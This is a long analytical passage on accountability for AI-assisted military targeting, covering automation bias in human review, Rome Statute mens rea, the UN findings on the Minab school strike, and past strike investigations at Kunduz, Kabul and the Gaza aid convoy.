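On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the US House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) reports testimony that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), lists five witnesses, who came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University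 of Massachusetts Boston.

This was testimony rather than a study of targeting staff, and at least two of the organisations campaign for limits on such technology. The point is still sound. A log of approvals shows that a person took the required step, but it would look the same if she had approved every name without reading the files. Assurances from the Pentagon and Palantir that humans approve targets therefore don't show whether those humans could have recognised a mistake.

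### Giving reviewers more control

A minimum review time is the easiest remedy to write into a rule, but most of Holbrook's participants deferred to the robot even though they could study the final photograph for as long as they liked. More time could not remind them of the symbol they had forgotten. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time.

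Extra time is therefore likely to help most when the reviewer can use it to check something. With twenty minutes and a translator, Christo's analyst could find out whether "launching soon" was a mistake, but twenty minutes with only the same machine translation would help her much less. Staff can also meet a minimum review time by opening a file and waiting, so a useful record would show which sources they consulted as well as how long the file was open.

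Independent evidence has the clearest theoretical support. Douer and Meyer find that people contribute significantly to the outcome only when they add something the machine lacks, such as a separate source of information or better judgement about what to do. Images on a second screen aren't independent evidence if the same software selected them, and neither is the opinion of a second analyst who reads the same outdated record. In Christo's case, a translator could listen to the original message, or someone who doesn't know his score could check recent photographs of the community centre.

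Kahn and colleagues cite 2025 work by Romeo and Conti as evidence that the most effective system designs encourage users to question outputs and verify them independently. They also warn that explanations that are too simple, or that demand too much effort, can increase misplaced trust. An on-screen explanation such as "high risk because of travel pattern" might therefore make the analyst more confident without giving her any way to check it.

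Holbrook and colleagues suggest another approach, which is to require people to deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or to provide the advice only on request. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which similar measures reduced overtrust when people planned healthy meals. However, the participants in Holbrook's experiments had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke. Making a first judgement evidently isn't enough to prevent overtrust when a person has little confidence in that judgement.

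Recording an analyst's judgement before they see the software's score is useful because it shows how often the software changed the analyst's mind and whether the change was an improvement. Doing this for every target would be hard, since the software is meant to search through more people than analysts can. A force could do it for a mixed sample of flagged and unflagged people, hiding the scores until the analyst has decided.

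Caps on the number of reviews address a weakness in minimum review times. If each review must take at least twenty minutes, an analyst can complete at most 24 in an eight-hour shift. If the software sends her 100 names, at least 76 will be waiting at the end, and her superiors will be tempted to shorten the review or make exceptions. A cap of 24 names per analyst forces the chief of operations to find more analysts or accept fewer targets. A delay could leave a real threat in place, so the force would need an exception for urgent cases and a named person who must justify each use. Even with a cap, an analyst could approve all 24 names without much thought.

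Neither Holbrook's experiments nor the aircraft studies varied how many cases people had to review in a shift, so they can't be used to estimate how many wrongful strikes a cap would prevent. An armed force could measure this in exercises by adding known civilians to the list, as the owner of the register's last row might do with former military sites. Suppose two analysts each review 100 names, including ten planted civilians, and each rejects 12. The first rejects nine of the civilians and three others, while the second rejects one civilian and 11 others. Their approval rates are the same, but only the first analyst is distinguishing civilians from fighters.

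The force could repeat the exercise with three minutes and with twenty, with and without a translator, and with 24 names a shift and with 100. Planted cases might also keep reviewers alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with machines whose accuracy varied.

If most analysts catch the planted civilians in twenty minutes but not in three, the chief of operations has to restore the longer review or explain why he accepted the extra mistakes. If he can't change the limit because a superior has ordered 1,000 targets a day, the superior should be accountable for the limit. The analyst is still accountable for what she was able to do, including whether she reported that she couldn't read the evidence in time.

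## Whether the law can reach the named person

Suppose Christo has died in a mistaken strike and the force has kept every record the allocation required. An investigator can name the officer who set the three-minute limit, the one who tested the translation software and the one who approved the attack. Whether any of them faces a penalty depends on the kind of case, because a war crimes trial, a court martial and a claim against a state each require different proof.

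### What a war crime requires

Article 8 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), lists war crimes. They include intentionally directing an attack against civilians or civilian objects, and intentionally launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage.

Under the general rule on mens rea in Article 30, the defendant must have acted with intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. She intends her conduct if she means to engage in it, and she intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". She knows of a circumstance if she is aware that it exists.

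The commander who approved the strike on Christo intended to attack him, but she thought he was a fighter, so she was not aware of the circumstance that would make the attack a crime. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes criminal responsibility if it negates the required mental element, as hers does. Her belief didn't have to be reasonable, because forming it carelessly would only make her negligent, and negligence isn't enough under Article 30. Heller's argument about honest mistakes rests on this rule, and Bo accepts that it also excludes criminal responsibility for accidents with military AI when the people who developed and used the AI lacked intent and knowledge.

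Under Article 85 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person commits a grave breach by wilfully making civilians the object of attack and causing death or serious injury. Member states must prosecute grave breaches. In its 1987 commentary, the ICRC took "wilfully" to cover recklessness as well as intent, but not ordinary negligence. For indiscriminate attacks, Article 85 also requires knowledge that the attack will cause excessive harm to civilians.

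Statistics about a system's errors make it harder to decide what a commander knew. In the earlier example, the software classified 1,000 people as fighters, including 50 civilians, and analysts who had three minutes per person caught only 20 of those civilians. If the analysts rejected nobody else, they confirmed 980 people, of whom 30, or about 3 percent, were civilians. A chief of operations who has seen these figures is practically certain that the process will kill some civilians. But for any one name on the list, he can truthfully say that the person was about 97 percent likely to be a fighter. A prosecutor might argue that the civilian deaths would occur in the ordinary course of events. The defence could reply that almost every commander knows a long campaign will include mistakes, and that the crime consists in directing a particular attack against civilians. The defence has the stronger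 argument under the present wording, although it weakens as the error rate rises.

Excessive harm is easier to connect to a person's knowledge, because the commander may foresee the deaths even when the target is correctly identified. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, describe such a strike in Gaza in late 2023. Israel had spent months looking for Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander, and used an experimental AI tool to estimate his location from intercepted calls. Commanders approved a strike despite warnings within the military that ensuring his death would require destroying several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians.

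In such a case the software has found the right man, and the legal issue is how much civilian harm the commander expected and how she weighed it against the military advantage. Records of the casualty estimate, the warnings and the legal advice could prove what she expected. The prosecution would still have to persuade a court that the harm was *clearly* excessive compared with the advantage of killing a senior enemy commander, and naming the officer who approved the strike doesn't help prove that.

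### The dispute over recklessness

A reckless person is aware of a substantial and unjustified risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk she should have noticed. In AI-supported targeting, the people who choose thresholds and time limits will seldom want civilians to die, but they may well know that their choices make civilian deaths more likely. Whether the law can reach them therefore depends heavily on whether recklessness is enough for liability.

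International courts have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough. In 2003 the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted Stanislav Galić, a general whose forces had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, and held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes doing so recklessly. An early ICC chamber also thought that consciously accepting a risk could satisfy Article 30. But in 2009 another chamber rejected this reading in the case against the Congolese militia leader Jean-Pierre Bemba, and in 2014 the court's appeals judges described the standard for foreseeing a consequence as "virtual certainty". Some lawyers still argue that Article 8 sets its own standard through the word "intentionally", which they interpret in line with the Protocol.

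The main argument for accepting recklessness is that a rule limited to intent and knowledge favours people who avoid finding things out. A commander who declines to read the error rates is safer from prosecution than one who reads them. The argument against it is that commanders always act on uncertain information, so a court could treat any approval that went wrong as a crime. Requiring the risk to be unjustified partly answers this objection. A commander facing an imminent rocket launch may be justified in approving a target after three minutes, but one working through a list of fixed buildings probably is not.

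An allocation can help greatly if recklessness is enough for a conviction. In Christo's case, the register might show that the chief of operations received trial results in which a shorter review left six times as many mistakes, and that he cut the review anyway. He could no longer claim that he was unaware of the risk. Prosecutors would still have to connect him to the attack, since setting a time limit is not the same as directing a strike. But under the ICC's current interpretation of Article 30, even complete proof that he knew of the risk might not establish a crime.

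### The UN mission's findings on Minab

The strike on the school in Minab has made this dispute practical. In September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The Council did not set up the mission to study AI, and the published accounts of its reasoning are about verification rather than software.

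The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission ruled out an errant missile and collateral damage from an attack on the naval compound next door. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that it also found the school was a clearly identifiable civilian object and saw no evidence of military use. The United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, but had not adequately verified it.

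The mission then judged that failing to update the intelligence and confirm that the building was a military objective went beyond negligence, because the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), an article on the campaigning website Antiwar.com, quotes the mission's conclusion that the US "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness". Anzalone's statement that the US "intentionally targeted" the school is easy to misread. On the mission's account, US forces meant to hit that building and recklessly ignored the possibility that it was civilian. The mission did not find that they knowingly set out to destroy a school.

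The anonymous officials who spoke to journalists emphasised an old record that nobody corrected, and their accounts don't mention the reported tip about a commander. If the mission is right, someone had a recent reason to take an interest in the site, and it is harder to excuse the failure to look at it closely by pointing to an outdated database.

The finding would be difficult to turn into a conviction. Fact-finding missions use "reasonable grounds to believe", a much lower standard than a criminal court's proof beyond reasonable doubt. The ICRC describes the crime the mission identified as part of customary law, but Article 8 of the Rome Statute has no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. An ICC prosecutor would probably have to charge someone with intentionally directing an attack against civilians or a civilian object, and would then face the court's narrow reading of Article 30.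 The Protocol's definition of indiscriminate attacks includes those that are not directed at a specific military objective. The mission presumably applied it to two missiles aimed at one building because it thought that an attacker who has not checked what a building is cannot be said to have directed the attack at a military objective.

The largest obstacle is that the mission attributed awareness to "the US", while a criminal court must find that a particular person was aware. In the officials' accounts, an analyst knew in 2019 that the site had changed, and commanders in 2026 knew that many records were old. A court cannot convict either of two people by combining one's knowledge of the school with the other's power to approve the strike. It could convict a commander of a crime based on recklessness if she personally knew that this record, or a group of records that included it, carried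 a serious risk of error, and she had no good reason to go ahead. To prove that, prosecutors would need to know who saw the alerts, what the alerts contained and who decided to bypass them. A register of functions and a log of alerts would provide this kind of evidence.

No court is likely to hear such a case soon. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction over the strike by a special declaration, but the United States would not willingly hand over its officers or logs. Other countries could try suspects under their own war crimes laws if they could arrest them. Gulf News notes that the mission's report is not legally binding, though its findings could help bring cases in international courts.

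The US government rejected the report. A White House spokesperson, Anna Kelly, said the Human Rights Council had spent decades "spouting unserious nonsense" and that only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the Trump administration had withdrawn from the Council over what it called anti-American rhetoric and antisemitism. In June, President Trump, citing an investigation, had said that "nobody" attacked the school on purpose. These responses don't address the mission's reasoning. Trump's denial that the attack was deliberate is compatible with a finding of recklessness. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) says the same report accuses Iran's own government of crimes against humanity, which makes it hard to argue that the mission's experts were simply taking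 Iran's side. The United States could answer the finding by publishing the Pentagon's investigation, including who received which warnings.

### Why command responsibility needs a crime

Prosecutors who can't convict the person who carried out an attack often look to her superiors. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is liable through command responsibility if all of these conditions hold:

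1. Forces under her effective command or authority committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction.
2. She knew about the crime or, in the circumstances at the time, should have known that her forces were committing it or about to commit it.
3. She failed to take the necessary and reasonable measures in her power to prevent or punish it, or to refer it to the authorities.
4. The crime happened as a result of her failure to control her forces properly.

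Civilian superiors, such as a company's managers, have somewhat more protection. They are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and only if the crimes concerned activities under their effective responsibility and control.

The "should have known" standard of command responsibility covers negligent commanders, but it applies only to a commander's awareness of her subordinates' crimes. The subordinate must still have had the mental state the crime requires, so command responsibility does not get around the problem of honest mistakes. If Christo's analyst honestly believed the score of seven, she committed no war crime, and her commander therefore did not fail to prevent one, even if the commander neglected every duty in the register.

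The position changes if a subordinate did commit a crime. Suppose the analyst knew that Christo was a trader but confirmed him as a fighter to raise her team's numbers, and two colleagues had complained that she did this regularly. The register would show which officer received complaints about false confirmations, when they arrived and what powers the officer had to suspend the analyst. This evidence is relevant to both the officer's control and her knowledge. It would not prove control conclusively, because a court looks for a real ability to intervene rather than formal authority. Records that the officer had suspended other analysts would be more persuasive.

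### Digital subordinates

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to close this gap by treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate". They write mainly about decision support, and they think the use of Lavender and Gospel in Gaza shows how a human's presence can create an illusion of control. Others have proposed strict liability, which would remove the need to prove fault, but Scharf and Bazzy prefer to extend doctrines that courts already apply.

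A commander traditionally has duties to train her subordinates, intervene when they are about to break the law, and discipline them if they do. For an AI-DSS, Scharf and Bazzy treat careful design, controlled testing and updates that correct errors or bias as the equivalent of training. They would apply the "should have known" standard to people who neglect these duties. They would also count developers, procurement officers, operators and other decision-makers as commanders. In Christo's case, those commanders might include the test director who never obtained samples of the local dialect and the chief of operations who cut the review time.

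They add the idea of "digital co-perpetrators", which adapts the law on accomplices. People would be responsible if they knowingly relied on AI systems in ways that made unlawful outcomes more likely. A commander who knew that the software often misread the dialect and kept using it where that dialect is spoken would be an obvious candidate.

The proposal suits the allocation reply because a register would identify who owed each of these duties. It also accounts for the danger of using untested software, which can be as great as that of sending untrained soldiers on patrol. If courts adopted the proposal, commanders would have a strong reason to ask for test results.

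The main objection, which Human Rights Watch raised about robots, is that a machine commits no crime for its commander to prevent. Scharf and Bazzy themselves cite the lawyer Guido Acquaviva, who warns that Article 28 of the Rome Statute concerns human subordinates and may leave a gap when a machine causes the harm. A court could disregard the software's lack of a state of mind and consider only the commander's failure, but it would then be convicting her of negligently causing civilian deaths, which the statute does not make a crime. Article 22 also forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, as they would be doing if they treated software as a subordinate.

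The proposal would also treat similar commanders differently. A commander has no command responsibility when a poorly trained analyst honestly mistakes Christo for a fighter, but could be a war criminal when poorly tested software makes the same mistake. Scharf and Bazzy could reply that the law should be stricter in both cases, but that is an argument for a new offence, which legislators would have to create.

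The idea of a digital co-perpetrator has a similar problem, since an accomplice needs a crime to assist. Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime through someone else who is not guilty. An engineer who rigged the scores so that an unsuspecting analyst would approve civilians as targets could be convicted on that basis, without treating the software as a perpetrator. But the engineer would need criminal intent, and someone who hides an error rate usually does so to keep a contract or meet a deadline.

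### Neglect of duty

Military law can punish a failure without proof of a war crime. Under Article 92 of the US Uniform Code of Military Justice, prosecutors can charge a service member with dereliction if she had a duty, knew or reasonably should have known of it, and failed to perform it, whether wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency. The duty can come from a regulation, an order or a standard operating procedure. British service law has a comparable offence of performing a duty negligently.

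A register is unusually strong evidence here. Suppose the release manager approved an update to the translation software without repeating the dialect tests. Her entry shows the tests were her job, and her acceptance shows she knew it. Prosecutors don't have to prove what she believed about Christo, or even that she had heard of him. If they also prove that her neglect of duty led to a death, the maximum penalty includes 18 months' confinement and a bad-conduct discharge.

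The same record can also clear the release manager. Military law distinguishes neglect from ineptitude, so a person who tries but lacks the ability is not derelict. A note that she had asked for speakers of the dialect and received none would therefore count in her favour.

A court martial also generally can't try dereliction more than five years after it happened. In the Minab case, that limit would probably protect anyone whose only failure was to leave the 2019 note in the wrong tool that year. But the record stayed wrong until 2026, and a register would identify the later holders of the post. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts could have committed an offence if they ignored a regulation requiring them to verify old records. If they had authority to waive the check, they may have used it badly without breaking any rule.

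Military discipline doesn't cover everyone named in the register. Many intelligence analysts are civilians, who usually face employment sanctions rather than a court martial, and a supplier's engineers are even further outside the military's authority. A conviction for dereliction also condemns an officer for neglecting her work, not for killing Christo, a civilian.

### The state's responsibility

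A state can be responsible for a strike even if every individual is innocent. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission set out in 2001, a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. The conduct of its armed forces is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders. The problem of many hands largely disappears, because an intelligence agency that left a record out of date and a command that failed to check it belong to the same state, and the state's responsibility doesn't depend on which of them erred.

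The claimant still has to show a breach. The duty to verify targets extends only to what is feasible, so a state that takes every feasible precaution and makes a reasonable mistake may have broken no rule. Human Rights Watch's *Middle East conflict attacks on civilians and harms to children must end* (2026) argues that the United States apparently did not take all feasible precautions at Minab. Records from the matrix would help settle such a claim. If trials showed that a twenty-minute check with a translator caught most mistakes, and translators were available, the state would struggle to argue that a better check was not feasible.

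A responsible state owes reparation, which can include compensation and an acknowledgement of the wrong. But few courts can order the United States to pay, and victims' families usually depend on their government to press the claim. After the Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner, Iran sued at the International Court of Justice. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without admitting liability, and no court ruled on who had been at fault.

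The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts" to make states pay more often. In 2016 she used the term for serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons. The state would be liable for these even if no individual had acted intentionally or recklessly. *War Torts* (2022) extended the idea to lawful acts of war that harm civilians. Under the broader version, Christo's family could claim compensation even if the force had taken every precaution.

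Requiring states to compensate families, even for lawful attacks, would cover deaths that criminal law can't. A ministry that had to pay for those deaths would have a financial reason to find out which function kept failing, and the register would be more useful for that than for proving fault. However, rich states might treat the payments as a routine expense, and most states are unlikely to accept liability for lawful attacks. Families also wouldn't learn who made the decision unless the scheme required an explanation.

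### Suppliers and engineers

The ICC can try people but not companies. An engineer or executive could be guilty of assisting a war crime, but Article 25 requires an ordinary accomplice to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime. Selling software that sometimes misidentifies civilians does not meet that test. Bo stresses that control over these systems is spread across their lifecycle and that programmers share in it. This is a good reason to investigate programmers, but it does not by itself show that they acted with the required purpose.

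Scharf and Bazzy's suggestion that developers could count as commanders works only where a developer keeps effective control. A company has little control if it delivers a finished program and leaves, but more if it operates the platform every day and can withdraw a faulty update. A register could show who held that control.

Civil claims face different barriers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine pilot who drowned when he could not escape from his helicopter, the US Supreme Court gave military suppliers a defence against some claims about defective designs. The defence applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not. Foreign civilians face further obstacles, including the wartime immunities that ended the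 Vincennes lawsuits.

The condition about warnings makes records useful as evidence. If a supplier told the army's release manager that the software failed on the local dialect, it can use the record of that warning in its defence, and she has to explain what she did about it. If the supplier knew about the failure and said nothing, it may lose the defence. The army could also have a contract claim if the contract required the supplier to test the software on the dialect. Palantir has denied responsibility for the Minab data, according to Hindustan Times, citing Bloomberg. If its contracts support that denial, a complaint that Maven missed a stale record would need another legal basis.

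### Missing proof and missing crimes

An allocation is most useful to a prosecutor when someone has committed an offence and is hiding behind the system. If Christo's analyst knew that he was a trader, she could still tell the court that she had just trusted the score. She might well go free, but a log could convict her if it showed that a translator had corrected the phrase "launching soon" and that she had read and deleted the correction.

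When everyone involved was honestly mistaken, better records make an acquittal more certain. They prove that the analyst believed the score, that the commander believed the analyst and that neither had seen a reason to doubt the score. Some of their colleagues may have neglected their duties, and the state may owe reparation, but none of this amounts to a war crime, however complete the records are.

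A legislature could change that by making it an offence to recklessly neglect an assigned targeting duty when the neglect leads to a civilian's death. The register would then define the duty and help prove that the named person was aware of the risk. Such a law could fairly apply only to strikes carried out after it took effect. It would give function owners a reason to put less in writing, so the legislature would also have to punish failure to keep records.

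## Whether institutions act on the record

An armed force can reprimand an officer, remove her from command or end her career based on its own inquiry, without going to court. Investigators of several well-known strikes knew who had made the mistakes, so what happened to those people gives some idea of what a register would change.

### Kunduz, Kabul and the aid convoy in Gaza

Before dawn on October 3, 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, for about half an hour and killed 42 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity that ran the hospital, had given US forces its coordinates. Three generals from outside the command in Afghanistan investigated, and US Central Command published a redacted version of their report in April 2016. The crew was looking for a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized. A minute before firing, they sent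 the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters, which didn't notice that these matched an entry on its list of protected sites. Sixteen service members, including a general, received administrative penalties such as reprimands and removal from command. Central Command accepted that some of them had broken the law of armed conflict but brought no criminal charges because the mistake was unintentional.

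The Kabul strike of August 29, 2021 killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Staff had watched an aid worker's car for about eight hours and mistaken him for a bomber. According to a military inquiry quoted by Airwars, trees and a courtyard overhang had limited the drone camera's view. The Pentagon defended the strike until journalists reconstructed it, and admitted the mistake after 19 days. The Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication but found no violation of law. He left discipline to commanders. The heads of the two commands concerned recommended no punishment, and the defence secretary agreed.

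On April 1, 2024, Israeli drones hit three cars belonging to the charity World Central Kitchen in succession, killing seven people. The charity had agreed on its route with the military. Israel's inquiry, published four days later, found that the officers responsible had mistaken the passengers for Hamas fighters and that the attacks on the second and third cars broke standing procedures. The military dismissed two officers and reprimanded three commanders senior to them. Mark Binskin, a former head of the Australian armed forces, reviewed the case for his government because one of the dead was Australian, and he also found serious failures to follow procedure. When he reported in August 2024, the Israeli military's chief lawyer was still considering whether to open a criminal case.

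| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Gaza convoy, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed | 42 | 10 | 7 |
| Main investigator | Generals from outside the command in Afghanistan | Air Force inspector general | Israeli military's fact-finding body |
| Penalties | 16 people, all administrative | None | Two dismissals, three reprimands |
| Criminal charges | None | None | None announced by August 2024 |
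| Known role of AI | None | None | None |

AI played no known part in any of these strikes. The Kunduz attack took place before Project Maven existed. Israel was using AI elsewhere in Gaza in 2024, but the official findings on the convoy describe people misreading drone video and failing to pass on a message.

The punishments seem to have differed because the other two inquiries found broken rules and Said's did not. How much investigators knew can't explain the difference, since Said had the video and could question the people involved. If broken rules made the difference, that favours allocation, because a register creates specific duties and an investigator can see whether someone neglected them. But politics may also have mattered. Six of the seven people killed in the convoy were foreigners, most of them from countries friendly to Israel, and their governments immediately demanded answers.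 Three famous cases are too few to separate these explanations.

### The Minab investigation

The Pentagon began its inquiry into the school strike quickly. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence* that the first two stages of the usual damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week. On March 13, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that a general from outside Central Command would lead a higher-level investigation. Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Pentagon elevates investigation into Iran school strike*, identify it as a "15-6", an administrative inquiry, named after an Army regulation, that usually involves sworn statements and can lead to discipline. An official told NPR (*Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026) that investigators would interview everyone involved, from the strike's planners to those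 who carried it out.

According to Amnesty International USA, a White House spokesperson also said on March 10 that the Pentagon would release a full report of the results. President Trump had said the day before that he was willing to live with whatever it showed.

The outside general submitted his findings to Central Command in April, where they stayed. In May its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the inquiry was "complex" because the school stood on an active cruise missile base, but that it was nearing its conclusion, as Stewart and Zengerle (2026) reported. In June Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon said publicly that the investigation was ongoing, but by October officials were telling reporters that it had been nearly complete for several months, according to The Straits Times, and Hegseth's advisers had told some staff about the plan to hold the report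 until after the elections on November 3.

As of early December 2026, the elections have not led to any publicly known release of the report, and no one is publicly known to have been penalized. On November 22, the causes of the strike were still officially unexplained, according to 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian news item based on reporting by The Atlantic.

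Cohen's sources describe a second omission. After a notable strike, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, almost always carry out a third stage of assessment, examining all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Nobody had ordered this stage by early July. A US official replied that the outside investigation was meant to replace it and that the delay came from errors that went back years and involved many layers of the organisation. The sources thought both reviews could have gone ahead together. They also suggested a motive: the agency's assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites had contradicted Trump's claims, and its director later lost his job. The sources are anonymous, so this remains an allegation, but an analyst deciding how frankly to write would know what had happened to the director.

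Members of Congress have tried to force publication. In July more than two dozen Democratic senators asked for an unclassified account and a plan to prevent a repetition, as Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of its completion, and the Senate's draft also seeks its release. In mid-October negotiators were still combining the two bills. The House version is weak because its 30 days begin only when the investigation is complete, and the Pentagon can keep saying that it isn't. It would also give the report to a committee, not to the public or the families in Minab.

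The Army's handling of an Iranian drone strike that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait the day after the Minab strike is a useful comparison. By mid-November, the Army had briefed at least three of the soldiers' families. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a heavily redacted report of nearly 400 pages, which the Army has not published. So the Pentagon can finish a long inquiry into the first days of this war and explain it to relatives. The families were still frustrated by what they saw as a lack of accountability. In AP's *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*, an official said the investigators had looked for facts rather than wrongdoing, and they recommended no discipline. A wounded officer said he wanted someone outside the Army to investigate.

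### Duties without owners, and an owner without staff

The Pentagon's programme for preventing civilian harm comes close to a real test of assigning functions. After the Kabul strike, the department adopted an action plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by September 2025. A May 2026 review by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) found that the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four by February 2025, but had not fully completed any by the deadline.

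Poor allocation of responsibility was one reason. The plan came out in August 2022, but its steering committee did not assign offices primary responsibility for completing its actions until December 2024. Many actions belonged to every combatant command and counted as complete only when all of them had finished. The inspector general also blamed slow hiring and weak tracking of progress.

The programme then lost money and people. In February 2025 the acting undersecretary for policy and the Army secretary each proposed major changes to it. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department acted as if he had. They stopped funding a database of civilian harm that had been on track for first use in October 2025, and the steering committee stopped meeting. An official at one command said it didn't want to spend resources on a programme that might change significantly.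 That is an understandable way to manage a budget, but it let the programme shrink without anyone having to take responsibility for the cuts.

Since 2018, the law has required a senior civilian official to oversee the department's policy on civilian casualties, and the deputy undersecretary for policy holds that duty. The inspector general recommended that he produce a plan to ensure the department obeys the law. His superior, the undersecretary, replied that reviews were under way and did not agree that such a plan was necessary. The inspector general could only mark the recommendation "unresolved" and ask again.

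Critics thought the review too mild. It concluded that the department "may not comply" with its own policy, but Just Security reads its findings as showing that the department is breaking both that policy and federal law. A former head of harm assessment at the department's civilian protection centre called the review a "whitewash" in The Intercept (2026). In Congress, Representative Adam Smith told the head of the Army, "You are in violation of the law right now", according to Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program*. On either reading, a named official did not keep the staff and tools needed to perform a duty set by federal law, and no consequences followed.

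The missing database could also have helped the United States corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept reports that on the day the review came out, the commander of the Iran campaign said the country had no means to do so.

### A strike that may or may not have used AI

On February 2, 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria in retaliation for an attack on a US base in Jordan. Central Command's chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said afterwards that computer vision had helped find the targets. BNN Bloomberg called this statement the strongest known confirmation that the US military used AI to identify targets it then hit. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The military later accepted that it had killed a civilian and sent his family a condolence letter in January 2025. His brother says the family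 received no payment.

For their joint investigation *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), Airwars and The Independent asked Central Command whether AI had contributed to the mistake. A spokesperson first replied that a comprehensive internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

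A record may still exist despite the spokesperson's answer, and someone with access to the target file might be able to settle the matter quickly. But Airwars has read hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to select the target. If that is normal practice, the internal investigation could have been thorough by its own standards without anyone asking about software.

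Assigning every function to a named person would fail if nobody recorded which systems contributed to each strike. The register connects each function to its owner, but investigators start from a death and also need a record connecting the strike to the functions. Suppose the force that killed Christo had filled in every row of its matrix but kept no such record. The test director could truthfully say that she doesn't know whether her translation software was involved, and the officer who set the threshold could say the same about the score. If the commander blamed the software and the supplier denied that anyone had used it, the investigator could not tell who was right. None of the software's owners would have to explain anything, even though all eleven owners had been named.

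The force also couldn't learn from its mistakes. It wouldn't know which strikes had used software, so it couldn't compare them with the others.

A usage record need only list, for each target, the systems that contributed, the version of each, what the screen showed and when, and who relied on it. Part of this already exists. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said in 2025 that his agency had created a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. But keeping the label attached is difficult. If an analyst copies coordinates from a labelled image into a target file without the label, the next reader will take them for human work. The record also has to identify the particular output that someone relied on, because a platform like Maven can be involved in nearly every strike of a campaign, and simply recording whether AI was used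 would soon be useless.

### What enforcement would add

Logs should be preserved automatically as soon as anyone credibly reports civilian deaths, before commanders decide whether the report is true. The records officer in the matrix would take a copy that the strike team can't alter. If logs are missing, she has to explain why. An inquiry can treat the loss as a separate failure, but it shouldn't assume the analyst is guilty because somebody else lost the evidence.

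Investigators need independence from the people they investigate, but the Minab case shows that this isn't enough. The general came from outside Central Command, but he had to hand his findings to Central Command. In Kabul, too, an outside investigator established what went wrong, and commanders inside the chain of command recommended the response. An independent inquiry should therefore report to someone outside the command concerned, such as an inspector general with a duty to inform the legislature. However, Just Security points out that the Pentagon's inspector general abruptly lost his job in 2025 and that his successor's background has raised doubts about the office's independence.

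The investigators also need the right skills and sources. Just Security's *In the U.S. Strike on an Iranian School* draws on a study of more than 200 earlier 15-6 investigations, in which the assigned officers often lacked training in interviewing or in civilian harm. They relied mainly on the military's own records and rarely spoke to survivors or visited the site. If a record is wrong, investigators who consult only that record will repeat the error. Investigating an AI-supported strike also requires someone who can read the model's logs and reproduce its output with the version used on the day of the strike.

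A deadline for publication should run from the date of the strike. Under a 180-day limit, the Minab report would have been due on August 27, more than two months before the elections. The Pentagon could have asked for more time, but it would have had to justify the request publicly to someone with the power to refuse it.

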